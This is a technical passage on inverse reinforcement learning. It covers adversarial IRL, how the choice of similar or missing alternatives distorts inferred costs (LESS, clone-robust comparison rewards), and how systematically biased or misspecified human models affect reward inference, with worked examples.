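Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran what they believed was the first experimental test of this GAN. It learned very poorly, because judging whole trajectories gives estimates with a high variance. They replaced trajectories with single steps:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

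The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s), or the learned reward plus an entropy bonus. (The background section of the paper prints this reward with the opposite sign, but the algorithm has it right.)

This version imitates well but returns a reward of little use elsewhere. At the optimum, f(s,a) equals log π(a|s) for the expert's policy. That is the trivial solution from the ferry example, in which the driver's dislike of ferries appeared as a cost of turning left. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues recommend, splits f into a reward g and a shaping term built from a potential h:

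f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward may depend only on the current state, so it cannot be attached to a turn. For the ferry example, take γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end of the trip. Matching the driver's log-probabilities gives

g(junction) + h(ferry) − h(junction) = −2.30

g(junction) + h(road) − h(junction) = −0.11

g(ferry) − h(ferry) = 0

g(road) − h(road) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first and using the other two gives g(ferry) − g(road) ≈ −2.2. The method now attributes the driver's dislike to the ferry itself. If roadworks swap the destinations, a robot with this reward turns left towards the long road, as the driver would.

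Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic and *decomposable*. Dynamics are decomposable if the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state determines both functions up to a constant. The chessboard from the section on ambiguity is not decomposable unless the robot can wait in place, because a potential based on colour adds an amount that depends only on the current square. If the true reward depends on actions, for example by penalising effort, a g that depends only on the state cannot represent it.

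In simulation, AIRL matched GAIL at ordinary imitation and did much better after large changes to the dynamics. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, not people, so the experiments did not test how well AIRL works when human behaviour departs from the model.

Later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly in some settings. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is caused by the reinforcement learning inside the method, not by its structure. They prove that the reward transfers if P minus the identity matrix has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of the expert's transition probabilities between states and |S| is the number of states. They also show that a large random matrix almost always meets this condition.

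The condition appears too weak. A robot that wanders over all 64 squares of a chessboard without waiting meets it, with a rank of 63, but an extra reward for white squares remains undetectable. A large random matrix is also a poor model of a robot's surroundings, because it allows a jump from any state to any other. Zhang and colleagues may still be right that noisy training causes many failures. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only samples from the current policy, then training in the new environment with one that reuses old samples.

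### Lag, collapse and instability

Alternating the updates saves computation, but the policy always lags behind the cost. If we fit θ in the mug example without importance weights, using the earlier step size of 5 and the policy for the previous θ at each update, the estimate overshoots to 3.15 on the third step and falls back to 1.44 on the sixth before settling towards 1.905. It climbed steadily with an up-to-date policy. If the policy lags by two steps, the estimate keeps oscillating and never settles. Importance weights correct for the lag on average, but they vary more the further the policy falls behind. Smaller cost updates avoid both problems but make training slower.

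The policy can also collapse onto one of several good routes. The divergence KL(q‖p_θ) penalises a policy heavily for visiting unlikely trajectories but only lightly for missing likely ones. If two routes are equally good, a policy that always takes the same one falls short of the best possible value by only log 2, or 0.69. A Gaussian controller often cannot cover both routes without also covering the bad trajectories between them, so it covers only one. Finn, Christiano and colleagues present this tendency as an advantage for producing realistic behaviour, at some loss of variety.

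The missing variety is a problem for inferring a cost. In the rug example, the rug adds w to the cost of passing a laptop on the left, and 90 of 100 people pass on the right. If the policy passes only on the right, the samples contain no trajectory that crosses the rug. The estimated loss is then 0.1w plus a constant, which falls without limit as w decreases, so the robot infers that people strongly prefer walking on the rug. Adding the demonstrations to the batch, with the correct density, includes the ten trajectories that cross the rug in the estimate of Z and gives the correct answer, w ≈ 2.2. This would not help if all 100 people had passed on the right.

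Adversarial training has a reputation for instability, and the 2021 study *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* warns that the rewards it generates may be unstable. In an ordinary GAN, the best discriminator changes whenever the generator does. With the special discriminator, the best cost is the same for every policy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues expected this to make training more stable, but they offered no experiment to show it.

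### When the alternation converges

A reviewer of guided cost learning asked whether interleaving the two optimisations could leave it stuck in a local optimum. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen et al., 2024) proves that a simpler, related algorithm avoids this. In each round, that algorithm takes one approximate policy step and one gradient step on the reward, without solving the planning problem in between.

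Over T rounds, the algorithm uses a step size for the reward proportional to 1/√T. The policy's average shortfall from the best policy for the current reward then also shrinks as 1/√T. Finding a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal, apart from any error due to the choice of features, takes on the order of 1/ε² samples from the environment, so halving ε takes four times as many. Making the best policy for that reward ε-close to the expert's policy takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, or sixteen times as many for each halving.

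The guarantee requires a linear reward with bounded weights, a finite number of states and actions, and policies that keep visiting the relevant states. It also requires a simulator that can start from any state and action, because each round runs separate trajectories from every state-action pair. None of these conditions holds for a PR2 robot with a neural-network cost. Many rewards can also make the same expert nearly optimal, so the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the true one.

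Researchers continue to use the alternating scheme outside robotics. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats sequences of fraudulent payments as demonstrations. At each step, the policy chooses the next payment from a list of sampled candidates, some based on changes seen in real fraud and some more random. A model adapted from the payment company's risk controls simulates whether the payment succeeds. The reward is linear in features such as switching cards on the same device after a rejection. Its loss is the unweighted difference between policy and expert features plus a squared penalty.

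He and colleagues report that the generated payments improved fraud detectors more than payments from other generative methods did, which shows that the policy produces useful imitations. Their analysts also used the reward weights as evidence of fraudsters' tactics, but better detection does not show that those weights are correct. Similarly, the PR2's success at pouring almonds did not show that it had learned the right cost.

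## Which alternatives the human is assumed to compare

The list of trajectories in the partition function is an assumption about the person. Including a trajectory assumes that the person could have taken it and weighed it against the others. If the list includes several similar trajectories, that kind of behaviour counts several times. Both choices affect the inferred cost, and the demonstrations alone don't determine either.

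### The duplicates problem

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem of similar options in 1960, as an objection to Luce's choice axiom. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, explain it with a train and two buses that differ only in colour. Suppose a traveller choosing between any two of these picks each half the time. Under Luce's axiom, all three then have the same desirability, so the train's share falls from a half to a third when the second bus is added. But a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of buses would presumably still take the train about half the time.

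The same thing happens in the mug example if the robot's list contains three nearly identical versions of the wide path, perhaps because a planner generated the same motion with slightly different wobbles. The person demonstrates the middle path once, as before. The best θ still makes the model's average closeness equal to 0.4, but the wide path now counts three times:

0.6 exp(−(1 + θ)) = 3 · 0.4 exp(−2.5), so θ = 1.5 − log 2 ≈ 0.807

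With one wide path, the estimate was 1.905, even though the person did the same thing in both cases. At θ = 0.807, the near path has a lower cost (1.807) than the middle path (1.823), so the robot now carries the coffee right past the laptop.

With n_near copies of the near path and n_wide copies of the wide one, the estimate is

θ = 1.5 + log(1.5 · n_near / n_wide)

With three copies of the near path and one of the wide path, the estimate is θ = 3.00 and the wide path has the lowest cost. A designer can therefore make the robot take any of the three paths by choosing which to duplicate. Extra copies of the middle path do not change the estimate, because that path's closeness already equals the demonstrated average.

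Few designers would list the same path three times, but Bobu and colleagues argue that the same effect is typical of real motions, which form a continuum in which some trajectories have many more neighbours than others. A motion through open space has many more neighbours than one that squeezes between two obstacles or takes a joint close to its limit. In most kitchens there is more room away from the laptop than right beside it, so an integral over all motions includes far more wide paths than near ones.

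The choice of coordinates also affects how much weight each alternative gets. Many joint motions can move the hand along the same path. If the robot integrates over joint angles, a hand path gets more weight when more joint motions produce it, which doesn't happen if the robot integrates over hand positions.

### Dividing by the density of similar trajectories

Bobu and colleagues proposed a model called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It builds on the *attribute rule* of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then chooses among the options that have it. In the bus example, suppose travelling by bus has a value of 3 and travelling by train has a value of 2. With one bus, the traveller takes the bus 60 per cent of the time and the train 40 per cent. With three buses, the traveller takes each bus 20 per cent of the time and the train still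 40 per cent. Under Luce's rule with the same values, the train's share would fall to 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

To apply this to motions, Bobu and colleagues treat a trajectory's whole list of feature values as its single attribute. If N(τ) trajectories have the same features as τ, the attribute rule becomes

P(τ) = [exp(−c(τ)) / Σ exp(−c)] · 1/N(τ)

where the sum counts each distinct set of features once. The person chooses among sets of features by the Boltzmann formula, then picks evenly among the trajectories that share them.

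In a continuous space, two trajectories almost never have exactly the same features, so N(τ) would always be 1. LESS therefore replaces the count with a total similarity. The similarity s(τ,τ′) is largest when the features match and falls towards zero as they move apart:

p(τ) ∝ exp(−c(τ)) / ∫ s(τ,τ′) dτ′, with s(τ,τ′) ∝ exp(−‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖² / 2σ²)

The sum over distinct features is the same for every trajectory, so it drops out. The integral in the denominator estimates the density of trajectories around τ in feature space. The bandwidth σ determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar.

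In the mug example with three wide paths, each copy has a density of 3 and the other two paths have a density of 1. Together the copies contribute 3 · exp(−2.5)/3 = exp(−2.5), the same as a single wide path, so the estimate returns to 1.905.

That calculation assumes a bandwidth σ wide enough to group the copies and narrow enough to keep the three paths apart. With σ = 1, the near and middle paths also count as similar, and the estimate is only 1.29. As σ grows further, all trajectories count as similar, their densities become equal, and LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model, with its estimate of 0.807. LESS also reduces to the Boltzmann model if σ is smaller than the differences between the copies, because they then count as separate options.

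Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth σ that maximises the summed log densities of the sampled trajectories. As printed, the formula includes each trajectory in its own density estimate. That term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so maximising the sum would always give the narrowest bandwidth available. Statisticians usually avoid this by leaving each point out of its own density estimate.

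LESS also makes an assumption about what people do when costs don't matter. Let ρ(f) be the density of trajectories with features f. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of seeing features f is proportional to ρ(f)·exp(−θ·f). Under LESS with a narrow bandwidth, ρ(f) cancels, so the probability is proportional to exp(−θ·f). When the cost weights are zero, people therefore choose evenly over trajectories under the Boltzmann model and evenly over feature values under LESS. Each of these distributions is a baseline in the sense of relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The LESS baseline depends on the scale the designer uses to measure closeness, so switching to a squared scale would change it.

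### How people chose among similar routes

Bobu and colleagues tested the two models in a browser-based study with 80 recruits. People chose a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control group saw two equally long routes, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and chose the left one 47.5 per cent of the time. A third route, through the obstacle, served as an attention check, and the researchers excluded three people who failed it. A separate group saw the same routes plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns.

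The control group's choices give odds of 0.475/0.525, or 0.905, for the left route against one on the right. With three routes on the right, the Boltzmann model predicts that 0.905/(0.905 + 3), or 23 per cent, will go left. LESS treats the right-hand routes as one option and predicts 47.5 per cent. In fact, 41 per cent went left, so people in effect treated the three right-hand routes as about 1.3 routes.

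The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, the test treated the control group's 47.5 per cent as exact, even though that group had only 40 people. In the control group 19 of 40 people went left, and in the other group 15 of 37 did. A likelihood-ratio test that allows for sampling variation in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the Boltzmann model. The evidence still favours LESS, but it is weaker than in the published test.

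The study also leaves open how a robot would know that the right-hand routes are similar. Bobu and colleagues set the densities by hand, at 1 for the left route and 3 for each route on the right. A robot whose only feature was length would treat all four routes as copies of each other and predict 23 per cent, as the Boltzmann model does. LESS therefore needs features that capture what people regard as similar, even when those features have no effect on cost. In a simulation, the researchers generated choices using two position features that they then hid from the learner. LESS still inferred the cost better than the Boltzmann model did, though Bobu and colleagues caution that explaining why will take more experiments.

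### Learning too little and too much

The density around a demonstration also affects how strongly the robot updates on it. Take the earlier case where θ can only be 0.5, 1.5 or 3 and the person takes the middle path ten times. Adding copies of some paths to the list changes the Boltzmann posterior as follows:

| Copies in the list | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each path | 14.9% | 55.6% | 29.5% |
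| Three of the middle path | 22.0% | 45.7% | 32.3% |
| Three each of the near and wide paths | 10.5% | 63.2% | 26.3% |

In the second row, the demonstration lies in a dense region. Whatever θ is, there are other good trajectories nearby, so the demonstrated one is never very probable and the robot learns less from it. Bobu and colleagues call this *under-learning*. In the third row, the demonstration is isolated while the alternatives are crowded together, and the robot *over-learns*. LESS gives the first row's posterior in all three cases.

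In one of their simulations, a robot had to learn from demonstrations whether to keep away from each of two obstacles. Most of the demonstrated paths avoided both and lay in a sparse region, but two passed closer to the bottom obstacle and lay in a denser one. LESS gave weight to both groups, and its posterior was split between a person who avoids both obstacles and one who avoids only the top one. The Boltzmann model gave almost no weight to the two exceptional paths and strongly favored a person who avoids both. This answer was correct only by luck, because the model would have favored the wrong answer just as strongly if the two exceptional paths had been the isolated ones.

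However, the case for using LESS depends on how well it describes real people. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who followed LESS and people who followed the Boltzmann model, with eight true costs and 150 random sets of demonstrations for each. Each model was more accurate than the other when the simulated people followed it.

### How much the posterior depends on the sample

A sample of motions can contain accidental duplicates. Suppose the robot in the mug example draws ten paths and gives them equal weight. If it draws five near, three middle and two wide paths, the formula for copies gives θ = 2.82. If it draws two near, three middle and five wide, θ is 0.99. The robot takes the wide path with the first estimate and the middle path with the second. A larger sample would still reflect how the robot draws its paths, as with the earlier methods that leave out importance weights. LESS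 estimates the density from the sample itself and divides by it, so both samples give 1.905. LESS can't make up for a path that is missing from the sample.

Bobu and colleagues examined this with a real seven-joint robot arm. Twelve people guided it by hand as it carried a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table in case it slipped, away from a laptop, and away from the person's body. For each task, the researchers drew ten sets of trajectories at each of five sizes (10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000). They computed a posterior from each set, then measured how much the ten posteriors at each size differed by summing the KL divergences between every pair.

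On the laptop task, when a separate posterior was inferred from each person's single demonstration, the results varied significantly less under LESS than under the Boltzmann model with 10, 30 or 100 samples. There was no difference with 300 or 1,000 samples. The trend was similar on the table task. On the task about the person's own body, the two models differed significantly only at 1,000 samples. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations for this task were more ambiguous.

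When they pooled all twelve demonstrations for a task, the result reversed, and the LESS posteriors varied more than the Boltzmann ones. They attribute this to over-learning. With twelve demonstrations, at least one is likely to fall in a sparse region of whichever sample the robot draws. These isolated demonstrations dominate the Boltzmann posterior, so if they all point to the same cost, the posterior hardly changes from sample to sample.

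A stable posterior can be inaccurate. A robot that ignored the demonstrations would produce the same posterior every time and get a perfect score on this measure. The arm study could not measure accuracy because nobody knew the twelve people's true cost functions. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether the Boltzmann model is the better choice when there are many varied demonstrations.

### Duplicates in comparisons

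Similar options can also distort rewards learned from comparisons. Developers of language models often show an annotator two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward to many such choices using the Boltzmann formula with two options. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the effect of near-copies in the set of answers.

Here the developer knows what each annotator was choosing between, which removes one source of error. If all the annotators share the same reward, the fitted reward approaches it as comparisons accumulate, with or without copies. When annotators disagree, no single reward fits all the comparisons. The usual method, maximum likelihood with a squared penalty, then ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others.

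Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank answer A first and the rest rank it last, while 75 per cent prefer B to C. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, and B wins the average of 40 and 75 per cent, which is 57.5. Adding a near-copy of C changes nobody's opinion of A or B, and A still wins 60 per cent, but B now wins the average of 40, 75 and 75 per cent, about 63, and overtakes A.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard method is not robust to near-copies, but that a version giving less weight to answers with close neighbours is. In the example, A returns to first place if C and its copy each count for half. This weighting closely resembles LESS. In a test where language models wrote and annotated answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the standard method's reward much more than the weighted method's.

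### When the robot assumes the wrong options

Counting every option once would still leave the question of which options belong on the list. Suppose the person takes the middle path ten times, and θ is again 0.5, 1.5 or 3. This time there is one copy of each path, and the robot makes three different assumptions about which paths were open:

| Assumed choice set | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
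| Near, middle, wide | 14.9% | 55.6% | 29.5% |
| Near, middle | 0.4% | 6.2% | 93.5% |
| Middle, wide | 79.6% | 19.3% | 1.1% |

If a stool blocked the wide path, the second row is correct. The person kept as far from the laptop as they could, and probably cares a lot about it. A robot that doesn't notice the stool uses the first row and concludes that the person turned down a safer path ten times. If it also wrongly believes that the near path was blocked, it uses the third row and almost rules out the value that is probably true.

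*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two bags infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. Both bags were on the shelf, so the robot would make this mistake even with a correct list of the physically possible choices.

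If the person does something that is not on the robot's list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied the errors that a robot cannot detect this way and sorted them into five classes. The letter in each class's name shows whether the best option across both lists was available to the person (A) or appeared only on the robot's list (B). The number shows whether the robot's list omits some of the person's options (1), includes options the person didn't have (2), or does both (3).

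They simulated each class 24 times, using four grids in which a traveller crosses patches of lava on the way to a goal. The simulated person always chose the best option available to them. *Regret* is the true reward the robot loses by planning with the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so a negative value means the error helped.

| Class | Robot's list | Best option open to the person | Mean regret | Highest regret |
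|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too short | Yes | 0.04 | – |
| A2 | Too long | Yes | −0.04 | – |
| A3 | Both | Yes | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| B2 | Too long | No | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| B3 | Both | No | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the errors usually didn't change the robot's behaviour. Average regret was also close to zero in the three A classes. The averages for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign, since swapping the two lists turns an error of one class into an error of the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that regret averages zero whenever the person would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely in one order as in the other. Under these conditions a particular error can still do harm, but every such case has a mirror image in which the robot does better with the wrong list than with the right one.

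B3 was by far the worst class. When the robot's list omits the person's bad options and includes good ones they didn't have, the demonstration can be the worst trajectory on the list. In one simulation, the person could choose only between two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long trip and time in lava. The third row of the mug table shows the same reversal. However, B3's average of 2.06 comes from a few very bad trials, and its standard error is about 1.3 (standard deviation 6.4 over 24 trials).

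The lists in these simulations were mostly random, but one experiment used a plausible human bias. The word "goal" suggests the end of the trip to a person, so the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these crossed lava. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. That extra route led to a regret of 0.67, nearly three times the average for class B2.

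### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Some error in the list of alternatives is unavoidable, and researchers disagree about which way to err. Freedman and colleagues suggest a long list, because it makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a short one. They consider people who operate a robot arm with a joystick, some of whom have disabilities. Suppose such a person can't avoid spilling three quarters of a cup of coffee. If the robot assumes they could have done anything, including spilling less, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

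Jonnavittula and Losey conclude that a long list of the person's possible alternatives makes a robot overconfident, while a short one makes it cautious. They compared the worst cases for a person who always picks the best option available. If the list is too long, the robot can become certain of the wrong reward. If it is too short, at worst it contains only the demonstration, which is then optimal for every reward, so the robot learns nothing.

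Freedman and colleagues found the reverse in their simulations. Robots with short lists tended to be overconfident and those with long lists underconfident. The results differ because the proof assumes a perfect person and the simulations a noisy one. If the person is perfect, removing an option from the list can only allow more values of θ. In the mug example, all three paths together leave only θ = 1.5, while the near and middle paths alone leave both 1.5 and 3. If the person is noisy, each unchosen option also provides evidence against the values of θ that would have made it attractive. Leaving the wide path off the list removes the evidence against a high θ, and the robot's posterior in the second row of the mug table is 93 per cent certain. If the wide path was in fact open, the robot is wrong to be so certain, and the proof that short lists are safe does not cover this case.

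The two recommendations also concern different people. In the simulations, a long list did no measurable harm when the person could perform the best option, as a skilled demonstrator often can. The joystick user couldn't, so a long list falls in class B2, where average regret was higher than for lists that were too short (0.23 against 0.04). With 24 trials per class, that gap could easily be due to chance.

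Watching for longer is a slow way to find out what a person can do, because people demonstrate what they want and not everything they are capable of. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone with β = 5 can either tilt the mug or flip it over, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent. (This puts the two rewards at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1.)

Their robot instead builds the list from the demonstrations. It adds slightly distorted copies of each one, versions that need fewer joystick commands, and versions in which the commands change less. This assumes that anyone who produced the demonstration could also have produced something similar or simpler. If the simpler versions spill more coffee than the demonstration did, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

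Ten students tested this method on a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. In one task the arm's sideways motion also tilted the cup, and in another the researchers added noise to the arm's movements. The method estimated the intended reward weights more accurately than either Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted choice set or a version that added only distorted copies. The students also preferred it. But Jonnavittula and Losey had designed every task so that nobody could demonstrate the intended behaviour, and a short list helps most in that situation. If a skilled operator tilts the cup slightly on purpose, and the simpler versions tilt it further, the same robot will infer that the operator wanted it upright.

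## Demonstrators who depart from the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model allows for random mistakes, which average out over many demonstrations. But when a person makes a systematic error, one that goes in the same direction every time, the cost function inferred with the model reflects the error as if it were a preference.

Suppose the person stands at an angle from which the mug always looks half as close to the laptop as it is. Their true θ is 1.5, so the middle path is the best one, but they choose as someone with θ = 0.75 would:

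| Path | Accurate view | Halved closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 28.6% | 41.3% |
| Middle | 42.7% | 39.2% |
| Wide | 28.6% | 19.5% |

With unlimited demonstrations, the estimate converges to 0.75. At that value the near path costs 1.75 and the middle path 1.80, so the robot carries the coffee right beside the laptop. The designer can't detect the problem from the fit, because a Boltzmann model with θ = 0.75 reproduces the person's choices exactly. A shopper who never notices the cheaper bag of peanuts makes the same kind of systematic error.

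### A person who does not look far ahead

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a short-sighted demonstrator on a grid with two rewards. The demonstrator plans at most four steps ahead, so only one of the rewards affects their choice, and they walk to it. Someone who fit the Boltzmann model would do this only if the other reward were not much larger. A learner that assumes the model therefore infers that the demonstrator doesn't much want the other reward, when in fact they never considered it.

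Suppose the nearby reward is worth 1 and the distant one is worth either 0 or 4, with equal prior probability. Ignoring the cost of the walk, a Boltzmann person with β = 1 chooses the nearby reward 73 per cent of the time if the distant one is worth 0, and 5 per cent of the time if it is worth 4. The short-sighted person chooses the nearby reward every time. After one such demonstration, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model gives the value of 4 a probability of 6 per cent. After ten, it puts the odds against 4 at over 700 billion to one. A learner that modelled the short-sightedness would stay at 50 per cent, since the person would make the same choice in either case. If the distant reward is worth 4, the robot would have done better to ignore the demonstrations.

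Chan and colleagues studied such errors in simulation, because nobody knows real people's true reward functions and real people have several biases at once. They started from the Bellman update, which computes the value of acting optimally:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · (r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′))

Each bias changes one part of it:

| Part changed | Simulated person |
|---|---|
| The maximum becomes a Boltzmann-weighted average | Chooses noisily |
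| P is raised to a power n and rescaled | Over- or underestimates their control over chance |
| P is tilted towards good or bad outcomes | Is optimistic or pessimistic |
| Rewards are compressed, with extra weight on losses | Is averse to losses |
| The sum of present and future reward becomes a maximum | Cares only about the most intense moment |
| The discounting changes (three versions) | Is short-sighted or impatient |

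The main test used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner computed the exact Bayesian posterior from up to 30 steps of behaviour. The score was the *log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the true reward.

### When known irrationality helps

When the learner knew the bias exactly, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made inference better than with a perfectly rational person. This is because rational behaviour often stays the same when the reward changes. On one grid, a rational person always detours round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a second, closer reward is worth 0 or 1. Someone who plans five steps ahead goes for the closer reward only if it is worth 1, so their choice reveals its value. Random errors can also be informative, which is why repeated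 demonstrations of the middle path narrowed down θ under the Boltzmann model.

A driving simulation showed the effect clearly. The driver had to merge between two cars and had one of four reward functions. The last column compares the true weights with those that Levine and Koltun's Laplace method recovered, where 1 means that the two sets of weights are proportional:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of recovered weights |
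|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

A learner that ignored the driver would have a log loss of log 4, or 1.386, so the driver who looked furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about the reward. That driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards, whereas the more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

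These results are for the most informative setting of each bias, which may not match how any real person behaves. For the illusion of control, that setting was n = 0.1, which describes a person who has the opposite bias and believes that outcomes are *more* random than they are.

Chan and colleagues found that when the learner assumed a biased person was Boltzmann with β = 10, the harm to inference was much larger than the differences between one bias and another, and the result could be worse than keeping the prior. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model, as did a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from a bias, rather than only limiting the harm, still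 requires a precise model of it.

### How far a small modelling error can move the estimate

No model of a person will be exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred cost. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's choices and the choices the model predicts for the same θ.

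The discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. It constructs a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, for every θ, but whose true θ is far from the estimate. The construction starts by picking a distant value θ⋆. For that value alone, it raises the probability density in a tiny window around each demonstrated action to the highest level the model ever reaches. The demonstrated actions are now the likeliest ones for a person with θ⋆. The windows are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, and the learner, which doesn't know about them, keeps its old estimate. (The theorem as printed puts the squared error above half of the largest possible value. An estimate in the middle of the range can't be that far from anything, and the construction guarantees only about a quarter.)

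In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1−a)^(1−θ). The learner sees a single choice, a = 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. The person's θ is actually close to 0, but they are constructed to be a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny window around 1. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence from the model is only about 0.006. However, the person picks a number in the window only about once in 3,400 choices, so the theorem depends on a demonstration they would hardly ever give. The researchers call the construction adversarial and think it is unlikely to arise in practice.

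The encouraging theorem assumes that the choice probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the logarithm of each probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c. The bound is then

E‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence at θ⋆)

where θ̂ is the estimate and the average is over the states that the person visits. The published proof takes one of its averages over the wrong distribution, but with unlimited data a shorter argument gives the same result. The learner's loss at any θ is a constant plus the divergence D(θ) between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions at θ. The estimate minimises this loss, and the loss curves upwards by at least c, so

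(c/2)‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ D(θ⋆) − D(θ̂) ≤ D(θ⋆)

This argument needs log-concavity only for the learner's model, which the designer can check, and not for the person.

For the person who sees closeness halved, D(θ⋆) is 0.042. This divergence is so small that even an observer who knew both sets of probabilities in the table would need about 70 trips to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the person's view was distorted. If θ lies between 0 and 3, c is 0.10, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.92. The actual error is 0.75, not far below that limit. The bound, which Hong and colleagues describe as linear, is linear in the *squared* error, so a designer has to cut the divergence to a hundredth to cut the guaranteed error to a tenth.

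Log-concavity can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid on which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Log-concavity fails for the same reason with the coin flip from the section on likelihood, which becomes more attractive as θ moves away from zero in either direction.

They also bound the divergence for particular biases. For a person who discounts the future by γ⋆ when the learner assumes γ̃, the bound is

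2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ⋆| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ⋆))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. In their grid experiments θ lay between 1 and 4, so the squared error could never exceed 9, and a bound of that size says nothing.

The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. On three grids, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves went astray or discounted the future too heavily. In *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In every case, the error in θ was small when the divergence was small.

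Ten people from the researchers' own laboratory also played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and treated it as the true human. They then moved the learner's model in stages from near-optimal play to this policy, and the error in θ fell as the model improved. This was a favourable test, because the learner's model moved straight towards the right answer and ended at it, whereas a researcher refining a model of real people doesn't know which direction is right. Each experiment also had only one unknown number to infer.

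### Which errors leave the best behaviour intact

Skalse and Abate ask a different question in their 2023 paper, which is what kinds of error a model can tolerate without any harm. Let f be the learner's model, which turns a reward function into a policy, and let g be the way the person really turns rewards into behaviour. The learner observes g(R⋆) and settles on some reward R with f(R) = g(R⋆). The model f is *robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

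- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are equivalent too, so the learner would succeed if its model were correct;
- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
- f and g are not the same.

Two rewards can be equivalent in a weak sense, if they have the same optimal policies, or in a strong sense, if they rank all policies identically. The results depend on which sense the designer needs:

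| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and even a correct model does not determine the ranking |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |
| Boltzmann, action by action | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong β |

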